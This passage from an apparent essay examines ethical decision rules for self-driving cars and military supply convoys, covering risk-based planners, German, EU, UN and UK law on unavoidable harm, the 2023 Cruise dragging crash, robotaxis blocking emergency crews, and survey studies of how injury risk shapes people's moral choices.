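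Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm. A neural network predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is, which gives the probability. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how abruptly the crash changes a person's speed:

> Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α)

Here *m* and *v* are the masses and speeds of road users A and B, and α is the angle between their directions. If a 2,000 kg car hits a standing 80 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.6 m/s and the car's by 0.4 m/s. A formula fitted to US crash data converts each speed change into a probability of serious injury, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. It leaves out age, gender and damage to property.

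The planner adds costs for discomfort and lost time to a risk cost, but considers only the risk cost when no path meets its safety requirements. The printed formulas contain two apparent slips, so this version follows the explanation in the text:

> J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- **J_B** is the average risk to all road users.
- **J_E** is the average difference in risk between each pair of them.
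- **J_M** is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1. A high γ stops remote dangers from dominating the total: with γ at 10, a harm of 0.5 counts as about 0.001.
- **J_R** is a discount for people who are responsible for the danger. Each person's risk is multiplied by a responsibility value from 0 to just under 1, and the planner averages the results.

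The weights *w* set the importance of each term. The printed version of J_R adds up the discounts without averaging them, so with three road users and a responsibility value of 0.5, it would reward the planner for increasing the responsible person's risk. Geisslinger and colleagues explicitly meant to prevent this.

Suppose a car is about to pass a cyclist while another car approaches. The risks below are invented and given in thousandths. Assume that nobody is to blame, that J_M is the same for both paths, and that the weights are equal.

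| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | J_B | J_E | J_B + J_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 1 | 8 | 0 | 3.00 | 5.33 | 8.33 |
| Pull out further | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.67 | 0.67 | 4.33 |

The planner pulls out, although this raises the total risk from 9 to 11. A planner that minimised total risk or protected only its passenger would pass close to the cyclist.

The equality term can lead the planner to accept added risk that helps no one. If two people face no risk and a third faces a risk of 4, J_B + J_E is 4. If all three face a risk of 4, the sum is also 4. With equal weights, the planner therefore rates the two outcomes the same, although the second endangers two more people without helping the third. With more weight on equality, it would rate the second outcome as better. The limit on acceptable risk would rule out only the worst of these cases.

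Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and the team designed others to be dangerous. They compared the planner with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk.

Both planners that accounted for risk lowered it for everyone compared with the standard planner. In the 100 riskiest cases for each group, the ethical planner exposed its own car to about the same risk as the selfish planner, but exposed others to much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car because a crash hurts them more.

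The simulated accidents supported this less clearly, because pedestrians and cyclists suffered similar harm under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attributed this partly to the small number of accidents and partly to errors in the risk model. The simulated road users didn't react to the car, so the team left out the responsibility term. The results therefore support the claim that the ethical planner distributes estimated risk more fairly with one set of weights, but they provide little evidence about injuries. The team left the choice of weights and the acceptable level of risk to society.

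*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that minimises risk from one road user's point of view and can switch to another's. Most risk-based planners use only the automated vehicle's point of view. Somebody still has to decide which points of view the planner should use and when.

### The law on unavoidable harm

German law already restricts what such a planner may weigh. The Act on Autonomous Driving, in force since July 2021, amended the Road Traffic Act to allow vehicles without a driver in approved areas. A vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics,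 such as age or sex.

The Act therefore requires a car to hit a parked van rather than a pedestrian, and forbids it to choose between a pensioner and a student by age. It doesn't expressly settle whether the car may hit one person to save five. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, but rejected sacrificing people who had no part in creating the risk.

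The Act also affects routine driving decisions. If a vehicle could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must bring itself to a safe state, usually a stop, and a human technical supervisor can then approve a manoeuvre. A rulebook that let a car cross a solid line to pass a parked van would need an extra rule requiring the car to enter this safe state and wait for approval.

The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles similarly ban weighing personal characteristics. They also ban prioritizing passengers' lives over those of people outside the vehicle, which seems to rule out the selfish planner in the simulations.

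United Nations rules focus on preventing collisions. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, forbids a system from causing reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. It also requires the system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another, which is very close to the fifth rule of RSS. The regulation doesn't specify whom a car should hit if it can't avoid hitting someone. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations scheduled a June 2026 vote on a broader regulation for automated driving.

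Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue safety principles intended to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It contains no rule for choosing between victims. The government planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services from spring 2026.

None of these laws sets the weights in a risk formula, but the German and EU bans may conflict with the responsibility discount. Geisslinger and colleagues wanted the discount partly to discourage people from stepping in front of cars they know will stop. These pedestrians are the civilian counterpart of the convoy's decoy. A child who runs into the road after a ball breaks the same traffic rule as an adult who steps out for fun. A planner that discounts the risk to both gives the child less protection because of a mistake that children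 make, while one that exempts the child arguably takes age into account. An engineer could avoid the problem by never discounting a pedestrian's risk, but that would remove the deterrent.

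## What carries over from military convoys to public roads

Armies and robotaxi companies increasingly use the same sensors and driving software, but they share methods of formal ethical reasoning much less. The ethical rules are the hardest part to transfer, because a rule that makes sense for a convoy in a hostile town can be illegal on a city street.

### Driving software in both directions

Much of the civilian industry grew out of a military competition. DARPA offered prizes for driverless vehicles, partly to help meet Congress's target for unmanned combat vehicles. In 2004 no entrant finished a course of more than 200 km through the Mojave Desert, and the best covered about 12 km. A year later five vehicles completed a desert course. One was a military truck from Oshkosh, which supplies heavy trucks to the US Army, but it finished outside the ten-hour limit. In 2007 the contest moved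 to the streets of a former air base, where six vehicles finished while obeying traffic rules. None of the courses had pedestrians, so a team could win without solving the problem of what a vehicle should do about a man in the road.

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 with engineers from the winning teams. The project became Waymo, which operates the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*.

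The Army ordered kits for its own trucks under a contract for 70 vehicles, with options for up to 150, according to Defense Daily's *Oshkosh Receives $49 Million To Automate Army Loading Trucks*. In 2025 the Army chose Carnegie Robotics and Forterra to develop a newer system for its supply trucks and hoped to field it as soon as 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping* (2025). Carnegie Robotics has since won the competition, and Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks* reports that a unit should receive prototypes by the middle of fiscal year 2027.

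Technology now also flows from civilian companies to the armed forces. In August 2025 the Army signed agreements worth about $15.5 million to put commercial driving software on infantry vehicles (John, 2025, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*). Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, is putting its system on a Marine Corps vehicle used for long-range strikes, according to *AI-enabled autonomous vehicles nets Kodiak AI a Marine Corps contract* (Daigle, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Army Moves on Self-Driving Battlefield Vehicles With Award* reported that, for an earlier Army contract, Kodiak planned to spend a year adapting its existing software and another year taking it off-road.

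The vehicles most similar to V0 are four supply vehicles that American Rheinmetall is building for the Army. Truck News' *American Rheinmetall taps Harbinger platform for Army autonomous logistics vehicles* says they use a commercial truck platform and will accept spoken commands from soldiers. Somebody will therefore have to decide what such a vehicle does when a soldier says "don't stop".

Off-road driving limits how much carries over from military convoys to public roads. In *Army picks 3 startups to fast-track self-driving squad vehicle* (Army Times), an Army official said that industry was "nowhere near where people think" and that the tests so far had taken place on trails and unimproved roads.

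Military equipment can also have civilian assumptions built in. The Army's new Oshkosh trucks have collision-mitigation braking like that on civilian vehicles, according to Shephard's *US Army to receive Oshkosh’s next-gen autonomy-ready trucks by December*. Braking for an obstacle is nearly always right on a motorway, but insurgents could exploit it to stop a convoy, so the Army has to decide whether a commander may switch the system off.

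### Could exception logic have prevented deaths?

The Naval Postgraduate School group believed its mission logic had civilian uses. In 2020, Brutzman and colleagues wrote that requiring such software "could possibly have prevented" deaths in recent airliner and self-driving car accidents. They named no accident and gave no analysis. Given the date, they probably meant the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018.

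Their claim is fairly plausible for the airliners. In both crashes, a flight-control program repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor, although the aircraft carried two. An exception that made the program stop and leave control to the pilots when the sensors disagreed might have saved both aircraft. Boeing's later redesign included a similar check. But planners would still have had to think of comparing the sensors, because tri-state logic lets them state exceptions without telling them which ones to look for.

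The Uber case is less favourable to exception branches. US investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept switching her classification between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and discarded her previous path each time. Its designers had not provided for pedestrians crossing the road outside marked crossings. Once the software recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for a second because it was designed to prevent unnecessary stops. An exception branch would have helped only if the software had recognised the danger sooner or the designers had chosen a better response.

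No carmaker appears to have adopted the group's mission language. The industry has its own fallback manoeuvres for situations that a car can't handle. The 2023 Cruise collision is a better test of the idea than either of these accidents.

### The case for hiring logicians

Selmer Bringsjord and Atriya Sen made a broader claim in 2016. They argued that makers of self-driving cars, with Daimler as their example, need computational logicians, and that ethical controls belong in the car's operating system. Their argument has five steps:

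1. A manufacturer wants its cars to be intelligent.
2. An intelligent car must be creative enough to use objects in ways that nobody designed them for.
3. A creative car finds plans that its engineers did not foresee, so it is autonomous.
4. A car can do great good or great harm, so it is also powerful.
5. A machine with all these properties needs logicians to verify its software, keep its reasoning readable, let it justify its actions in ordinary language, and build ethical limits into its operating system.

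An example of the second step comes from Bringsjord's own driving. He once got down an icy hill by steering into the kerb and snowbank about every five metres to slow down. A self-driving car might need the same resourcefulness, but it could also wait at the top and call for help. Most passengers would probably accept that, and few would call the car unintelligent. The argument therefore applies best to vehicles that can't wait, such as a supply truck under fire.

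The third step also makes the fifth harder, because engineers can't check a car's plans in advance if they can't foresee them. They can still prove that a limit holds whatever the plan is, which is the best reason for putting the limit beneath the planning software. Bringsjord and Sen repeat the Rensselaer group's earlier point that a separate module can be deleted. In their example, a police force removes a speed-limiting module so that a car can chase criminals.

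Their evidence was this reasoning and some tabletop demonstrations. In one, a robot threw itself in front of a toy car to save a doll of Bert from *Sesame Street*, which they classed as beyond duty. In another, one toy car met an obligation by nudging another off course. Neither demonstration compared a logic-based car with one built differently, and Bringsjord and Sen conceded that a company could build self-driving cars without hiring any logicians.

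Companies have largely done so. Some wanted formal rules, such as Mobileye's RSS and nuTonomy's rulebooks, but these govern the planner. No manufacturer appears to have put a deontic logic in a car's operating system.

Bringsjord and Sen's fifth reason to hire logicians bears directly on rescue. Act utilitarianism requires an agent always to do whatever produces the most good. A car that followed it would keep abandoning its passenger's journey for better causes, and a connected fleet of 250 million cars would always find more of them. The objection is sound, but Bringsjord and Sen asserted without argument that companies and regulators would choose act utilitarianism. A narrower duty, such as reporting any casualty the car detects, avoids most of the problem.

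### A car that moved with a woman underneath

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi ran over a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her trapped beneath it. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from an investigation that Cruise commissioned.

The woman was crossing against the signal. She had passed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver hit her there and knocked her into the path of the Cruise car.

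| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | She crosses the car's lane while it speeds up from about 9 to 22 km/h |
| −2.9 | The other car hits her |
| −2.0 | The software loses continuous track of her |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane 6.6 metres ahead; braking now would avoid any contact |
| 0 | The car hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
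| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest after dragging her about 6 metres |

Cruise had programmed the car to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, which usually means stopping somewhere out of the way. This is a sensible general rule. A car standing in a traffic lane may cause another crash or block an ambulance, and people had already criticised Cruise for stranded cars. A reasonable version of the rule would be:

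> O(pull over / collision and nobody in danger from the movement)

The software had wrongly identified the collision as a side impact and had no record of a person under the car. A theorem prover working from the same information would have approved the manoeuvre. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. The car stopped when it did because a wheel was slipping against her body. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 30 metres.

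A better rule doesn't require the software to know where the person is:

> O(stay still / collision and a person's position is unknown)

Koopman likewise recommended that a car not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear. That rule works only if the software keeps track of the person. Just before the impact, the software braked because the object ahead might have been a person, but it did not apply the same presumption when deciding whether to move again. Much as the law of war presumes civilian status, a car could presume that an unidentified object it has just hit is a person until somebody checks.

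This collision is also the best support for Brutzman and colleagues' claim. Their rescue drone halts and awaits orders in response to its final exception. If Cruise had programmed its car to do the same after any collision, the car would not have dragged the pedestrian. Remote staff had a video and audio link within five seconds, but the car was already moving by then. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging.

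The seconds before the collision partly support Bringsjord and Sen's argument. California requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care, including slowing down as necessary. The car sped up because a machine-learning system predicted that the pedestrian would be out of its way in time. The software had detected her on the crosswalk, so a simple check against explicit rules could have flagged the decision to speed up. Such a check would have helped less after the impact, because the software had wrongly classified it as a side impact, and a car able to explain its actions in plain English would have reported the same error.

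### Blocking rescuers

A rule that makes a car stay still whenever it is unsure can also lead to deaths. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car standing across a road in Austin, Texas, blocked emergency crews on their way to a mass shooting until a police officer moved it. Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026) reports three deaths and more than a dozen injuries in the shooting, but no evidence that the delay contributed to them. Legal Reader's *Robotaxi Malfunctions are Raising Safety Concerns* credits training under Texas regulations for the officer's quick response.

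The same article describes a power cut in San Francisco that left hundreds of Waymo cars stopped at dark junctions, some of them in the way of emergency vehicles. In late 2025 a Waymo car drove into a police standoff in Los Angeles, and another robotaxi drove into the scene of an armed siege in Atlanta. No single default suits these two cars and the one in Austin, because these two needed to stop or turn away before they reached the scene, whereas the one in Austin needed to clear the road.

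In July 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) described such incidents as a pattern. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* says that driverless cars had entered emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to recognise flares, smoke and traffic cones. In its letter to developers, NHTSA rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". It told them to focus on the problem immediately and scheduled meetings with them by the end of the month. Texas will require robotaxi companies to have licences and emergency-response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

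Getting out of the way is a duty not to obstruct. A duty to help would require more of a robotaxi, but the easiest part of naval rescue, finding and reporting, transfers well to roads. A robotaxi has cameras, a radio link, and no enemy who might trace the signal. The report has to reach someone who can help, though. Cruise's remote staff knew that a pedestrian was hurt, but Koopman found no indication that they or anyone else at Cruise had called the emergency services. A bystander called them about two minutes after the collision.

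### Two sets of duties

The Army can use a civilian truck's steering software with some changes, but copying its rulebook would put the wrong duties first.

| | Convoy | Public road |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Keep moving, with an exception for emergencies | Stop after an injury and help |
| People in charge | A commander and trained crews nearby | A company, with staff who may be far away |
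| Unexpected behaviour | May be a mistake or an enemy trick | Usually a mistake |
| Risk from stopping | Falls largely on soldiers | Falls on passengers and other road users |

**The duty to help.** California law requires a driver involved in an injury accident to stop immediately and give reasonable assistance, which can include arranging transport to a doctor. A convoy also has a duty to care for the wounded, but its commander may have good reason to move out of an ambush first. In most US states, a passer-by who did not cause the injury has no general duty to help, but German criminal law requires passers-by to help if they reasonably can. A robotaxi's rules for casualties it did not cause may therefore have to differ between jurisdictions.

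V0 travels with crews who know the plan and can compensate for some of the truck's limits. The Cruise car had no crew, and its remote assistants were in Arizona, more than 1,000 km away. A rule such as "halt and await orders" depends on the competence of the person giving the orders, and Senator Edward Markey (2026) told NHTSA that companies' standards and qualifications for remote assistants vary widely.

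**Deception.** Pedestrians usually aren't trying to deceive a car, so it doesn't need V0's estimate of the chance of an ambush. A robber or a prankster can still stop a car by standing in front of it, which may justify locking the doors and calling the police but hardly justifies driving at the person.

Soldiers have agreed to face some danger, and a commander may order them to accept more of it to protect civilians. Taxi passengers have only paid for a journey, so they can reasonably expect the car not to sacrifice them, but their fare doesn't entitle them to put more risk on a cyclist.

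### Who pays for the harm

An injured civilian is usually in a much stronger legal position on a public road than in a war zone. US law bars claims against the federal government for injuries that occur abroad or result from combatant activities in wartime, so the man in front of V0 would probably have to rely on discretionary payments. Someone injured by a robotaxi can sue the company.

Other countries make compensation simpler. In Britain, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. German law makes a vehicle's keeper liable even if nobody was at fault. In both countries, victims can be compensated before anyone determines whether the rules, the sensors or the maintenance failed.

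Punishment is a separate problem. Human drivers who obstruct rescuers face fines or prison, but it is unclear how NHTSA would punish a company whose car does so, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). Legal Reader reports that Cruise had to pay a $500,000 fine for leaving the dragging out of its incident report. California had already suspended the company's permits. Koopman thought the failure to disclose the dragging had arguably done more than the collision to end Cruise's operations. Unlike rules about braking, liability can therefore give a company a reason to preserve evidence and report honestly.

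### How the risk of injury changes people's choices

Most surveys about self-driving cars ask people to choose between certain deaths. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) instead presents a choice between chances of serious injury. De Melo worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, which also produced the convoy case.

Participants, all US users of the online work platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, programmed their own car for a sudden encounter with five pedestrians in a tunnel. The car could swerve into the wall and endanger the driver, or continue and endanger the pedestrians. Participants then watched a simulation without graphic images. They believed that three other people were making the same choice, but the researchers later told them that a computer script had made those decisions.

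| Experiment | Participants | What varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 | The same risk for driver and pedestrians, from 10% to 90% | Fewer people chose the wall as the risk rose |
| 2 | 276 | The two risks separately, at 10%, 50% or 90% | More chose the wall when the driver's risk was lower or the pedestrians' risk was higher |
| 3 | 111 | The driver's risk, with participants setting the pedestrian risk at which the car should switch to the wall | The switching point rose with the driver's risk but stayed below it |
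| 4 | 200 | What participants heard about other people's choices; the pedestrians' risk | More chose the wall when others usually did |

The printed statistics imply slightly larger samples in the second and third experiments (282 and 113), but the difference is too small to matter much.

Risk had a much larger effect in the second experiment than in the first. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much of the remaining variation a factor explains, the driver's risk scored 0.33 and the pedestrians' 0.28, while the shared risk in the first experiment scored 0.05. The smaller effect in the first experiment makes sense, because raising both risks together gives people a stronger reason to protect each side.

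De Melo and colleagues called swerving the "utilitarian" choice throughout, but it doesn't always minimise injuries. If the driver's risk is 90% and each of the five pedestrians' is 10%, swerving causes 0.9 expected injuries and continuing causes 0.5. A participant who continued in that case may have been minimising expected injuries, without any special concern for the driver.

In the third experiment, participants' average switching point was below the driver's risk, so they did not require equal danger before protecting the pedestrians. But this does not show that they gave everyone equal weight. A program that counted every injury equally would swerve once each pedestrian's risk exceeded a fifth of the driver's, or 10% if the driver's risk were 50%.

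The results are still evidence against an absolute rule such as "always save the pedestrians", at least as a description of what people prefer. De Melo and colleagues suggested giving owners some control over their cars' choices, within legal limits, to encourage people to adopt the technology. The case for personal settings doesn't carry over to convoys, because a commander also decides what risk his crews will bear, while a private owner mostly decides what risk to accept for himself and impose on strangers.

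In the U.S. Army's *Army researchers expand study of ethics, artificial intelligence* (2021), de Melo said the findings were particularly relevant to modernising the Army. But the participants made hypothetical choices as car owners, and the dilemma involved no enemy, orders or mission. The laboratory planned to study military dilemmas next.

The fourth experiment also suggests that such preferences may not be fixed. The driver's risk was always 90%. When each pedestrian's risk was 50%, for instance, some participants heard that 70% of people in earlier studies had chosen the wall, and others heard 20%. Those who heard the higher figures were more likely to choose the wall, although many in the other group also chose it. Engineers who use surveys to set rules for a car or truck may therefore get different rules depending on what they tell respondents about other people's answers.
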